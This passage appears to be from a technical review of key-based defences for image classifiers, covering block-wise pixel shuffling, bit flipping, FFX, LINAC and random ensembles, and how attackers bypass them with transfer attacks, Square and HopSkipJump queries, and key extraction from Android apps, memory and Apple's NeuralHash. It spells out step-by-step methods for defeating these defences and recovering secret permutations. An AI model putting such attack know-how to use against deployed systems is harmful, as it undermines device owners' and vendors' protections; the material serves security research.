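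The results of the individual attacks also fit this reading. When computed on the bypass, PGD left accuracy at 44.05%, Square at 48.59% and AutoAttack at 68.34%. AutoAttack is normally the most reliable of the three, but it probably stops changing an image as soon as the source model misclassifies it. Changes that only just succeed transfer poorly.

Rusu and colleagues say that they offer LINAC "without making any claims of robustness", and they call their figures "apparent" robust accuracy. Their caution is justified because 35.32% is only an upper limit. They don't report accuracy against PBA and the 23 source models combined, which can't be higher and is probably lower. They also trained only one bypass. Going from one reconstruction model to ten lowered accuracy from about 63% to 51%, and training several bypasses from different starting values might have a similar effect. An attacker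 could also use a larger h with hidden layers, and first train it to imitate LINAC with wrong keys, so that its output at least looks like a LINAC code.

Even at face value, the figure is less than half the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection keeps against an attacker who knows everything about it.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of LINAC since 2022. In the nearest work, *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and Baskin (2025) studied classifiers that also train a small network on each picture, but classify that network's weights instead of its activations. These withstood standard white-box attacks better than ordinary classifiers did. They attribute this to the training of the small network, which obfuscates the gradient, and their own attacks exposed the limits of the protection. If the same holds for LINAC,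 some of its resistance would remain after the key leaked, but only against attackers who try to differentiate through the training.

### Repairs that keep more of the network secret

The inventors of block-wise shuffling accepted that adaptive attacks can bypass it. Their paper *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* cites Rusu and colleagues and proposes a new version for ImageNet. They start from a public ConvMixer network that cuts pictures into 7 by 7 patches. They fine-tune only the patch embedding and the classifier head, the final layer that produces the class scores, for one pass over the data, using pictures shuffled with a secret key. They do this with five keys, and the finished system picks one of the resulting versions at random for each picture.

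The attacker in this threat model knows the method, the training data and the public weights between the patch embedding and the head, but does not have the keys or the new patch embeddings and heads. PBA needs a complete stolen network, so the threat model excludes it by assumption.

With one key, clean accuracy was 71.98%, compared with 80.15% for the undefended network. AutoAttack examples computed on the public original at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 64.74%. Examples computed on a copy that the attacker had fine-tuned with a guessed key reduced it only to 70.65%. The attacker who knew about the defence did worse than the one who ignored it, which suggests that the informed attack was weak. Against the random version, the designers used expectation over transformation (EOT) on the attacker's own set of guessed keys. This attack succeeded on 8.46% of images with one key, 10.93% with three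 and 14.77% with five, the most they tried.

If the whole model file leaks, so do the secret embeddings and heads. The blocks and patches coincide here, so an attacker could retrain each patch embedding on plain pictures as described above, then use EOT to average over the five bypass classifiers. This time the average would cover the transformations the defender uses. Nobody has tested this, but it combines two attacks that work.

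MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, adapted a large vision transformer to shuffled images. After they fine-tuned all of its weights, its clean accuracy was between 82.02% and 83.40%, depending on block size, compared with 85.10% for the undefended model. Its accuracy was between 79.58% and 81.45% on AutoAttack examples made using a copy that the attacker had fine-tuned with a guessed key.

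MaungMaung and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, here with 1.57% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed near 80%, but the guessed-key attack reduced accuracy to 51.56% with 4 by 4 blocks, 7.62% with 8 by 8 and 0.73% with 16 by 16. The attack needed neither the key nor the fine-tuned weights. They suspect that the adapted patch embedding doesn't fully capture the transformation. A network that changes so little probably learns to handle shuffled images in general, whatever the key, as the bit-flipping classifiers with large blocks seem to have done.

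They did not try PBA on the fully fine-tuned models either. They assume the attacker has the public model but not the fine-tuned weights, although they propose classification on phones and cars, where the weights are on the device. With 4 by 4 blocks, the unknown matrix would again have 2,304 entries.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes a random ensemble of models that each use a different shuffling key. It relies on a finding that adversarial examples transfer less well between models with different keys. This helps against an attacker who has the wrong model, but someone who has stolen all the models could fit one matrix to each.

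### Recovering the permutation from the weights alone

Both PBA and the key searches use labelled images as well as the weights. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which uses shuffling to make stolen networks useless, describes a similar swap search guided by accuracy on a batch of images. According to the paper, the attacker can't be sure the search has succeeded without knowing how well the correct key would perform. This is a small obstacle on a standard data set, where anyone can look up such a network's usual accuracy.

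None of these studies tries to recover the permutation from the weights without using any images. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) comes closest to discussing this, though it concerns attacks that tamper with a network's weights. Its defence reorders and rescales the channels of each layer according to a secret key. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the researchers don't claim that the defence provides cryptographic secrecy. They expect that the running averages some networks store for each channel could reveal coarse groups of channels, though not the order within a group.

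Shuffling may leave a clearer trace in the weights of a vision transformer. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, and the columns of an ordinary patch embedding tend to be similar for neighbouring positions. If this similarity survives training on shuffled pixels, an attacker could try to recover the columns' original order by looking for the arrangement in which neighbours match best. This is untested, and it wouldn't carry over directly to a convolutional network, whose filters cross block boundaries.

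Labelled pictures are usually easier to get than the weights. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for example, are public. If the training set is private, an attacker would have to collect and label similar pictures. But fitting 2,304 numbers should take far fewer than the 50,000 pictures that Rusu and colleagues used, because each small picture contains 64 blocks.

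## What can an attacker do by only running the device?

An attacker who can submit images to a keyed classifier and see its outputs doesn't need the key, because the device scrambles every image correctly before classifying it. AprilPyone and Kiya concede this in their paper on voting among nine classifiers. In their tests, the Square attack succeeded 98.86% of the time against a single shuffling classifier and 99.19% of the time against an undefended network.

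### Square: an attack that needs the scores

The Square attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, uses the scores that a classifier gives to each class. It tries to lower the margin between the correct class y and its strongest rival:

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

If "cat" is correct and scores 0.7, and the runner-up "dog" scores 0.2, the margin is 0.5. Once it drops below zero, the classifier gives the wrong label. The attack has four steps:

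1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move the red, green and blue values up or down by the full budget ε, at random. Send the picture and note the margin.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, toss a coin and set the whole square to ε above or ε below the original values.
3. Send the new picture. If the margin is the lowest so far, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
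4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture (7 by 7 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image), and the last cover a single pixel.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on three older, undefended ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries. It needed 197, 73 and 31 queries on average and failed on at most 0.3% of images. For the third network the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. The 13/255 budget is generous. AprilPyone and Kiya used 8/255 and allowed 2,000 queries per image.

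The squares suit convolutional networks, whose small filters react most strongly to compact patches of changed pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, the attack needed 339 queries on average instead of 73. Keyed shuffling also scatters the pixels of a small square, but only within each 4 by 4 block, and a square that covers a whole block still covers it after shuffling. The attacker therefore probably needs some extra queries, but too few to affect the success rate at a limit of 2,000.

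Hiding gradients doesn't help against Square either. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose misleading gradients made PGD work badly. For changes of ℓ2 length 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square left 2.4%.

### HopSkipJump: an attack that needs only the label

Many devices show only a decision. For example, a phone app may print one label, and a car either brakes or doesn't. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack for this case. It starts with a misclassified input and reduces its difference from the original, whereas Square starts with a change within the budget and searches for one that causes an error.

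To find a starting point, the attacker adds random noise to the original picture until the label changes, as *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, explains. The attacker then mixes the noisy picture with the original and halves the interval repeatedly, which is a binary search, until the mixture lies almost exactly on the boundary where the label flips. From there, three steps repeat:

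1. **Estimate a direction.** Send many copies of the boundary picture x, each with a small random change, and see which ones the classifier gets wrong. Average the changes, counting those that caused an error as positive and the others as negative.
2. **Take a step** in that direction, away from the correct label. If the step is too long and the label becomes correct again, shorten it.
3. **Return to the boundary** with another binary search towards the original picture.

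The estimate in the first step is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is a small step size, and φ is 1 if the classifier gets the changed picture wrong and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the attacker tries four changes. Brightening the first pixel or darkening the second causes an error, and the opposite changes don't. The average is (0.5, −0.5), so the attacker should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. One label carries very little information, but many labels together recover the direction that a gradient would have given.

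Attacks of this kind usually need thousands of queries per picture to make the change too small to notice, and keyed shuffling doesn't add to that number. A random direction of length 1 is still a random direction of length 1 after shuffling, with every direction as likely as before. The network behind the key therefore receives the same mixture of test pictures as if the attacker were working directly on scrambled ones. Shuffling also keeps straight lines straight, so the binary search works as before. The same argument covers bit flipping, which only mirrors some of the values. It doesn't cover FFX, because the FFX lookup table turns a small change into a large jump, and HopSkipJump relies on a fairly smooth boundary. Square doesn't need a smooth boundary, so it is the more natural attack on FFX, though AprilPyone and Kiya's query tests with the correct key covered only shuffling.

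LINAC doesn't stop such attacks in principle, because it also encodes the same picture the same way every time. Its designers tested it only against attackers who couldn't query the working classifier.

### No account, no server log

Online services have some protection against query attacks. Chen and colleagues point out that Google's image service limited requests to 1,800 a minute, and that a service can treat a burst of very similar pictures as fraud. The rate limit alone is weak protection, since an attack with 2,000 queries would still take only 67 seconds, and one with 20,000 would take 11 minutes. Monitoring matters more because it can stop an attack before it succeeds.

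*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of how hard an attack is. When a filter looks for forbidden content, each query it flags may get the attacker's account slowed down or closed. Label-only attacks send many flagged queries. The paper's improved attacks send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often need many more queries in total.

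This trade-off disappears when the attacker owns the device. The attacker can disconnect it from the network and run it all night, and flagged pictures have no consequences. The only rate limit is the device's speed. A manufacturer could add a counter or a detector for similar pictures, but the attacker may be able to reset it or buy a second device with the same key and weights.

The attacker needs precise control over the input. This is easy with an app that opens saved pictures. It is harder with a car, because the lens and changing light would obscure differences of a few grey levels, so the attacker has to feed images into the connection between the camera and the computer.

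### A vote among several keys

AprilPyone and Kiya defended against query attacks with a vote among nine classifiers, which reached 95.56% clean accuracy and kept attack success below 9% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacks had access to the scores of only one classifier, and their other results suggest how much of the protection depends on this restriction.

SPSA succeeded less often as the visible classifier's block size moved further from the 2 by 2 blocks used by the other eight. Its success rate was 30.95% with 4 by 4 blocks, 17.39% with 8 by 8 and 8.90% with 16 by 16. The number of voters mattered much less. Accuracy under SPSA was 86.97% with nine classifiers and 83.69% with three.

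AprilPyone and Kiya also compare the vote with adversarially trained networks, on which the same attacks succeeded for 20% to 40% of images. But the attacks on the adversarially trained networks used the scores of the network that decided the label, so those networks faced a harder test.

The vote always gives the same label for the same picture, so HopSkipJump, which needs only that label, can follow the vote's decision boundary as it would any other classifier's. The best available evidence on attackers who see the output of the whole ensemble comes from later work by Kiya's group.

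### A random choice among keyed transformers

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) fine-tunes four vision transformers, each on images shuffled with its own key in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For every query, the system shuffles the picture with each key, runs all four networks, and averages three or four of the outputs, picked at random, so the same picture can get different scores each time.

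They tested it with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with Square. The attacker knows the method, the training data and the public network the designers started from, but not the keys. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gradient attack column uses APGD-ce, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size.

| System | Clean | Gradient attack | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
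| Undefended transformer | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed, always averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed, random choice | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| Five keyed, random choice | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |

A single key gave no protection against Square, and neither did four keys whose outputs the system always averaged. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under Square was 7.37% with the fixed average and 67.01% with the random choice, so the improvement against queries comes from the randomness. Similarly, *Closing the Gap* reports that most randomised defences without keys fail against an attacker who has the model, but that random noise in the input can hinder query attacks.

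This randomness easily misleads Square, which keeps a change only if it gives the lowest margin so far. Suppose the true margin is 0.40, but the random choice of networks makes each measured margin fall between 0.35 and 0.45. After one measurement of 0.35, the attack rejects most useful changes because the improvement they bring is small compared with the noise.

With four networks, however, there is very little randomness. The system can pick all four outputs or leave out one of them, so each picture has only five possible answers. Say the networks give "cat" 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The average of all four is 0.70. Leaving out one network at a time gives 0.63, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.77. An attacker who sends the same picture again and again will see these five numbers and no others. The full average is easy to pick out, because it equals the mean of the other four. If m is the full average and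 mᵢ the average without network i, the score of that network is

$$s_i = 4m - 3m_i$$

so the attacker can even work out the four separate scores, here 4 × 0.70 − 3 × 0.633 = 0.9 for the first.

If all five combinations are equally likely, seeing them all takes about 11 repeats on average. It takes about 17 if the system first chooses between three and four outputs with equal probability. An attack with 2,000 steps would then need up to 34,000 queries, or about 19 minutes at 30 pictures a second. These queries give the attacker the fixed average, against which Square left 1.54% accuracy. The finished picture still has to fool whichever combination the system picks, but the attacker can see all five answers and continue until they are all wrong. Five networks allow 16 combinations, which makes the same attack several times slower.

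Iijima and colleagues did not try an attack of this kind. They ran AutoAttack's four standard attacks, none of which repeats a query to remove the randomness. So neither ensemble's designers tested it against an attack built for it. The 76.29% is higher than the 71.07% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in their comparison, but that model was tested against an attacker who has all its weights.

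Using several keys helps if only some of them leak. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023), the first report on the design by Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, found that a gradient attack succeeded on 2.73% of images when the attacker knew one of the four keys, 71.74% with two keys and 99.90% with all four. But a device has to store all four, so an attacker who can read its memory would probably get them together.

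### Learning the secret from the answers

None of these attacks reveals the key. In other systems, attackers have recovered the secret just by querying the system. KIDS (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) looks for attacks in network traffic by comparing packets with a model of normal ones. An intruder who knows the model can disguise a malicious packet as a normal one. To prevent this, KIDS splits the contents of each packet into words at certain byte values, called delimiters, which are determined by a secret key. Without the key, the intruder doesn't know which words the packet will be split into.

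Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who can send packets and observe the reaction can recover this key with a small number of queries. The key determines which of the 256 possible byte values are delimiters, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, but the attacker can test each value separately. One way is to take two words that are common in normal traffic, join them with the byte in question and send the result. If the byte is a delimiter, the detector finds two familiar words; otherwise it finds one long unfamiliar word and treats the packet as more suspicious. With one test per value, 256 packets would reveal the whole key.

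Anagram, another traffic detector, used a secret mask to determine how it processed packets. According to *Randomized anagram revisited*, an attacker who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask. The attacker can then evade the detector more easily than if it had no mask.

Even without a key, most image classifiers first crop, resize or compress a picture in ways an outsider can't see. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single such step can make label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. In one example, the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool an ImageNet classifier rose from 3.7 to 28.5. The attack wastes effort on changes that the first step discards. For instance, if a classifier crops a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels, changes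 at the edges do nothing.

An attacker who knows the step can avoid this waste by attacking the cropped or resized picture and then computing the smallest change to the original that produces the same result. For cropping, this reduced HopSkipJump's average change from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as without cropping.

An attacker can find out which step a system uses by testing whether it discards a particular change. They guess a likely step, choose a picture so close to the boundary that almost any change flips its label, and add a change that the suspected step would discard. If the label flips, the guess was wrong, but if it stays the same over repeated tries, the guess was probably right. Sitawarin and colleagues needed only a few hundred queries to identify commonly used steps, and the attacker can reuse the answer for every later picture.

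This method doesn't carry over to keyed shuffling, because it chooses from a list of common steps and there are about 10⁶¹ ways to shuffle a 4 by 4 block. Shuffling also discards nothing, so there is no harmless change to test for. For the same reason, not knowing the permutation doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage, as the argument about HopSkipJump shows.

If a vision transformer's patches match the blocks, an attacker who knows nothing about the weights can't learn the key from the device's answers. Since W(Pb) = (WP)b, a network with first layer W behind the permutation P gives exactly the same answers as one with first layer WP and no permutation. Every other permutation also gives the same answers with a suitably reordered first layer, so no number of queries can identify the key. Such a classifier meets Carlini and colleagues' condition that nobody can extract the secret by querying,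 but query attacks still defeat it.

The device's answers are much more informative if the attacker also has the weights. The bypass attack by Rusu and colleagues uses labelled pictures to fit a substitute for the secret step. An attacker who can run the device could instead fit the substitute to its scores on any pictures, without labels. For shuffling with 4 by 4 blocks, the attacker has to find 2,304 numbers, and each new picture gives one score per class.

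## Can the key be read from the app or from memory?

An attacker who owns a device can often read the key from the app or from memory, unless secure hardware or obfuscated code hides it. The device scrambles every picture it classifies, so it must hold the key, or an equivalent, in usable form. The attacker may not need to find the key, because anyone who can see a scrambled picture next to its original can work out the permutation from two well-chosen blocks, even at the largest block size that AprilPyone and Kiya tested.

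### Where the key has to be

Anyone can download an Android app and unpack its archive of program code, model files and other resources. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that most models are in one of two standard folders in this archive. A developer who adds a keyed transformation can store the key in several places.

The most obvious place to look for the key is the program code. Apps usually resize and rescale each picture in their own code before calling the model, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models that run on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Shuffling would be one more step in this code, which would contain either the seed or the finished permutation.

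The developer could instead build the shuffling into the model file, as an index table that sets the order in which the network reads the input values. For 4 by 4 blocks, the table contains the numbers 0 to 47 in scrambled order, which makes it easy to recognise. A random list of 48 numbers from 0 to 47 has about one chance in 4 × 10¹⁹ of containing each number exactly once, so a search of the file for lists that do would turn up little except the key.

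With a vision transformer whose patches match the blocks, the key doesn't have to be on the device. Since W(Pb) = (WP)b, the developer can ship the reordered first layer WP and run it on unscrambled pictures. An attacker then has no key or scrambled picture to steal, but can run PGD directly on the shipped network.

A developer could also have the app download the key after installation. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, found 109 Android apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and concluded that these apps download their models. MaungMaung and colleagues propose a separate key for each phone or car, which would probably require a similar download because an app store normally sends every customer the same package. Each device would also need its own weights, which take up about 350 megabytes for their fully fine-tuned transformer (86.57 million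 weights at four bytes each).

A key that the app downloads is not in the app package, but it still reaches the device. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), an analysis of a service that classifies images on Android phones, explains that someone with full control of a phone can intercept a downloaded or encrypted model while the software loads it. Interception wasn't necessary for SafetyCore, because the analysis recovered its model from the stored files alone.

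Encrypting the key has the same weakness, because the app must decrypt the permutation into memory before it can shuffle an input. A classifier that handles 30 camera frames a second needs the permutation 30 times a second, so the attacker has many chances to read it.

### How often extraction works

Nobody appears to have measured how often attackers recover a keyed classifier's key from a real product. The closest evidence comes from studies of models and the secrets that protect them.

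Sun and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) shipped the model without encryption. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of such apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

The researchers then tried to get decrypted models out of memory. They ran the apps on their own phones and injected code that copied large blocks of memory, usually just before the app released them. They could start the machine-learning function in 29 of 82 apps, and some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered the decrypted model from 18 of the 29, or 62%, though the paper gives 66%. The method was deliberately simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably do better. But the researchers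 had picked most of the apps partly because their models were popular, so the share may differ for encrypted apps in general.

One of these apps, a malware detector, closely resembles a keyed classifier. It left its model unencrypted but encrypted the model's inputs, which were lists of more than a thousand features of the app being examined. The developer apparently expected the model to be useless to anyone who didn't know what inputs it needed. Sun and colleagues intercepted the decryption functions and read the decrypted feature lists. A keyed classifier also depends on a secret step between the raw data and the model, and an attacker could intercept that step in the same way.

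Companies that sell face-recognition models issue a licence, which their software checks before decrypting the model. The study also found that customers' apps often shipped with this licence as an unprotected file. In 60 cases, different companies used the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies. The researchers think much of this use is probably illegal.

Later work is more mixed on how easy extraction is. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of model theft from devices, conclude that ordinary encryption is highly effective against theft from large numbers of apps. Taking models from memory is only partly automatic, and the attacker must understand the machine-learning library and how it lays out a model. They also warn that managing the decryption key is a weak point, because earlier work found keys or licences inside the app package.

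*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports measurements from what appears to be the same review. Extraction from app packages succeeded for 48.81% of models. Methods that read memory or exploit physical side effects worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. These second-hand figures need some caution, because the 2026 paper also says the researchers extracted 16,500 models, but Nayan and colleagues give 16,500 as the number of apps in an earlier study, which yielded 211 models.

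*THEMIS* (2025) describes a pilot test of Sun and colleagues' memory method on several apps with encrypted models. The method failed on nearly half of them, either because the app used decryption functions that the tool didn't recognise or because the recovered model lacked information about its inputs and outputs, including how pictures are processed before they reach the model. For a keyed classifier, that missing information would include the key. For block-wise shuffling, however, PBA can replace the key without seeing a scrambled picture.

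DeMistify, a tool by Ren and colleagues, has the highest success rate. It finds the functions through which an app uses its model and writes scripts that call them. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, it could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps, or 82.73%. This does not necessarily reveal a key, but if the script calls a function that includes the shuffling, the app shuffles every picture for the attacker, who can then run a query attack such as Square.

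Secrets inside the operating system are not necessarily safer. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files, most of them from the system software that Apple distributes publicly, and found readable weights in 368, about a third. An index table in one of those 368 files would be just as readable. The count is somewhat generous, because 43 of the 281 blocks of weights passed a loose test for unencrypted numbers but would have failed a stricter one.

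They also found internal labels from Apple's model database in all 166 files of a newer format. Apple replied that this did not cross a security boundary. Apple evidently doesn't rely on the contents of these files staying secret, but a keyed classifier would have to.

An attacker who has the weights and the key still can't run PGD directly, because phones store models in formats that can classify but can't compute gradients. Huang and colleagues describe a tool called REOM, which converts such a model back into a form that computes gradients. A second tool, TIM, does the same and also reconstructs the app's code for preparing inputs, so the whole process can run elsewhere. If a keyed classifier shuffles its inputs in the app's code, the reconstructed code would include the shuffling.

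### Apple's NeuralHash

The best-known case of a model being extracted from a device together with its secret is Apple's NeuralHash, a program that gives each picture a 96-bit fingerprint meant to survive resizing and compression. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash to check photographs against a database of known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud.

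Later that month, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar showed that NeuralHash was already in Apple's operating systems, under disguised names, and published a method for extracting it. Its neural network turns a picture into 128 numbers. A separate file, labelled as a seed, held a 96-by-128 matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the 128 numbers gives 96 results, and the sign of each result sets one bit of the fingerprint. The fingerprint could not be computed without the seed file, but the file was stored next to the network, so anyone who could copy one could copy the other.

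Other developers soon ran the program on ordinary computers. Within about a day, one of them published two quite different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple said the program was not the final version, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022.

Apple's NeuralHash shows that keeping a secret in a separate file gives it little protection, even on phones from one of the largest manufacturers. The fingerprints had to match a common database, so the seed had to be the same on every device, and extracting it from one device revealed it for all of them. Unlike a keyed classifier, NeuralHash applied its seed to the network's output instead of the picture.

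### Reading the permutation from a scrambled picture

An attacker who can't find the key in the code or in memory can look for the scrambled picture instead, because the app has to pass it to the library that runs the network. *Breaking SafetyCore* notes that most of these libraries are open source, which makes the function that loads a model easy to find. The function that receives the picture should be just as easy to find.

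Suppose the attacker sets each colour value in a block to the number of its position. In the toy example with four positions, the permutation v = (3, 0, 2, 1) turns the block (0, 1, 2, 3) into (3, 0, 2, 1), which is v itself. This also works for the 48 positions of a 4 by 4 colour block and the 192 positions of an 8 by 8 block, because a colour value can be any whole number from 0 to 255.

A 16 by 16 block has 768 positions, three times as many as there are colour values, so a single block can't give each position its own number. Two blocks can, if the attacker writes each position as two digits in base 256. Position l gets these values in the two blocks:

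$$a(l) = l \bmod 256, \qquad c(l) = \lfloor l / 256 \rfloor$$

Position 600, for example, gets 88 in the first block and 2 in the second, since 2 × 256 + 88 = 600. Both blocks go through the same permutation. If output position k holds a′(k) in the first scrambled block and c′(k) in the second, its value came from position

$$v_k = 256\, c'(k) + a'(k)$$

Reading all 768 output positions gives the whole permutation. A CIFAR-10 picture has four blocks of this size, so one picture is enough.

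The app might first resize or compress the picture, which would change some of the values. The attacker can avoid most resizing by supplying a picture that is already the right size. To allow for the remaining errors, they can use only 16 colour values, spaced 17 levels apart. Position numbers then need three digits instead of two, and therefore three blocks, but each value can be off by up to eight levels without causing a mistake. Networks also commonly rescale their inputs by fixed numbers, which the attacker can read from the app and use to undo the rescaling.

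An attacker who can't choose the input, for instance because it comes from a camera, can use ordinary photographs instead. For each output position, the attacker looks for the input position that has the same value in every block. With 4 by 4 blocks, a CIFAR-10 picture provides 64 comparisons for each pair of positions. A wrong pair might match in half the blocks of a smooth picture, but if the blocks were independent, it would match in all 64 only about once in 2⁶⁴ cases. Neighbouring blocks in a photograph resemble each other, so the attacker might need a few pictures.

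Bit flipping is even easier to undo. It replaces a value p with 255 − p, which never equals p because 255 is odd, so comparing any block of any picture before and after the transformation shows which positions the key flips. With 4 by 4 blocks, one chosen block is also enough for the later scheme that combines shuffling with flipping. If the block contains each value from 0 to 47 once, the flipped values come out between 208 and 255, so each output value shows where it came from and whether the key flipped it.

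FFX takes a little more work because the attacker has to find both the encrypted positions and the lookup table. Two pictures are enough:

1. In the first picture, fill one block with the value 50 and another with 100. At the unencrypted positions, the output doubles from one block to the other. At the encrypted positions it almost certainly doesn't, because the cipher's outputs for 50 and 100 are unrelated.
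2. In the second picture, put different values at the encrypted positions until all 256 have appeared, and put 100 at the others.

FFX divides its output by the largest value. The attacker can work out this divisor from the unencrypted positions, because their values before the division are known.

The table shows how many blocks the attacker needs in each case.

| Transformation | Blocks needed, M = 4 | Blocks needed, M = 16 | CIFAR-10 pictures needed |
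|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bit flipping | 1 | 1 | 1, any picture |
| Shuffling and flipping together | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FFX | 13 | 3 | 2 |

FFX needs fewer blocks at the larger size because a 16 by 16 block has 384 encrypted positions, enough for all 256 values at once, while a 4 by 4 block has only 24.

These counts come from arithmetic, not an experiment on a real device, and they assume that the attacker can read the transformation's exact input and output. If the app shuffles the picture inside the model, the scrambled version may never reach the function that receives inputs, and the attacker would have to read the index table from the model file or stop the calculation partway.

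Two other keyed defences are equally exposed. The classifiers of Taran and colleagues reverse the signs of some DCT coefficients, so an attacker can compare a picture's coefficients before and after the transformation to see which signs changed. One picture with no coefficients close to zero is enough to recover each classifier's whole key. For the detector that rounds colour values up or down to prime numbers, one picture with no prime values is enough to recover all 3,072 secret bits.

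LINAC's output doesn't reveal its key as directly. But the starting weights of its small network take up only about a megabyte of memory, and an attacker who reads them, along with the fixed pixel order, can run LINAC on another computer without the 64-bit seed.

### How accurate is the classifier once the key is known?

An attacker who has the key can copy the complete classifier to another computer and attack it there, so the device's speed no longer limits the number of attempts. Few papers report accuracy under such attacks, but in those that do, little or none remains. AprilPyone and Kiya's attacks with the correct key always succeeded, and the random ensemble of four keyed transformers failed almost as completely once the attacker had all its keys.

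A partly correct key can also be enough for an attack. AprilPyone and Kiya's swap-by-swap search only estimated the bit-flipping key, but attacks using the estimate usually succeeded. An attacker who makes a few errors when reading the key from the scrambled picture would therefore still have a copy good enough to use.

MaungMaung and colleagues tested their ImageNet transformers only with guessed keys, but an attacker with the correct key could probably undo the defence. The network cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the shuffled blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels fit exactly inside these patches, so the shuffling only permutes pixels within each patch. The attacker can reorder the columns of the first layer to match and get an ordinary transformer that classifies plain pictures. The undefended transformer in the same tests had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and there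 is no reason to expect the resulting model to do much better.

There appears to be no published accuracy figure for LINAC against an attacker who has the key. Such an attacker could run the real encoding on the forward pass and use a bypass network only to estimate the gradient. This is BPDA with the forward pass that Rusu and colleagues' attacker lacked. Knowing the key can't make the best available attack weaker, so LINAC's accuracy against this attacker is at most the 35.32% left by the bypass attack.

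## Can secure hardware or obfuscated code keep the key hidden?

Secure hardware can often stop a device's owner from reading the key. This isn't enough to protect shuffling or bit flipping, because the attacker can work out a substitute for the key from the numbers that leave the protected area. Obfuscated code hides even less. A device that reveals only the classifier's answers frustrates an attacker who reads its memory, but it would protect a classifier without a key equally well, and query attacks work on both.

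### What a phone's key store protects

Android's key store lets an app use a cryptographic key that never enters the app's process, according to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*. The app passes data to a system service and gets back the encrypted, decrypted or signed result. Each app declares how its keys may be used, and the phone enforces this outside the app. The Android Open Source Project explains that the service stores the keys in an encrypted form that it can neither use nor reveal.

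The key can be used only inside secure hardware, either a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a separate chip called a secure element. Android calls the separate-chip version StrongBox. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor in iPhones, works on the same principle.

These stores encrypt and sign data, but they don't shuffle pixels. A developer could encrypt the seed with a key held in the store, but the store would return the decrypted seed to the app's ordinary memory. The store could instead keep the seed and use it to compute a keyed checksum of some fixed text, and the app could generate the permutation from that checksum. The seed would then never leave the hardware, but the permutation would still be in ordinary memory.

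A key store would not protect FFX encryption either. Even if it ran the cipher itself, the attacker could have it encrypt all 256 colour values and record the results in a table.

Intel, which built a trial version of StrongBox, says an attacker who controls the operating system can't extract the keys but may be able to use them on that phone. That would be enough to get the seed, because the store will decrypt it for the attacker as it does for the app.

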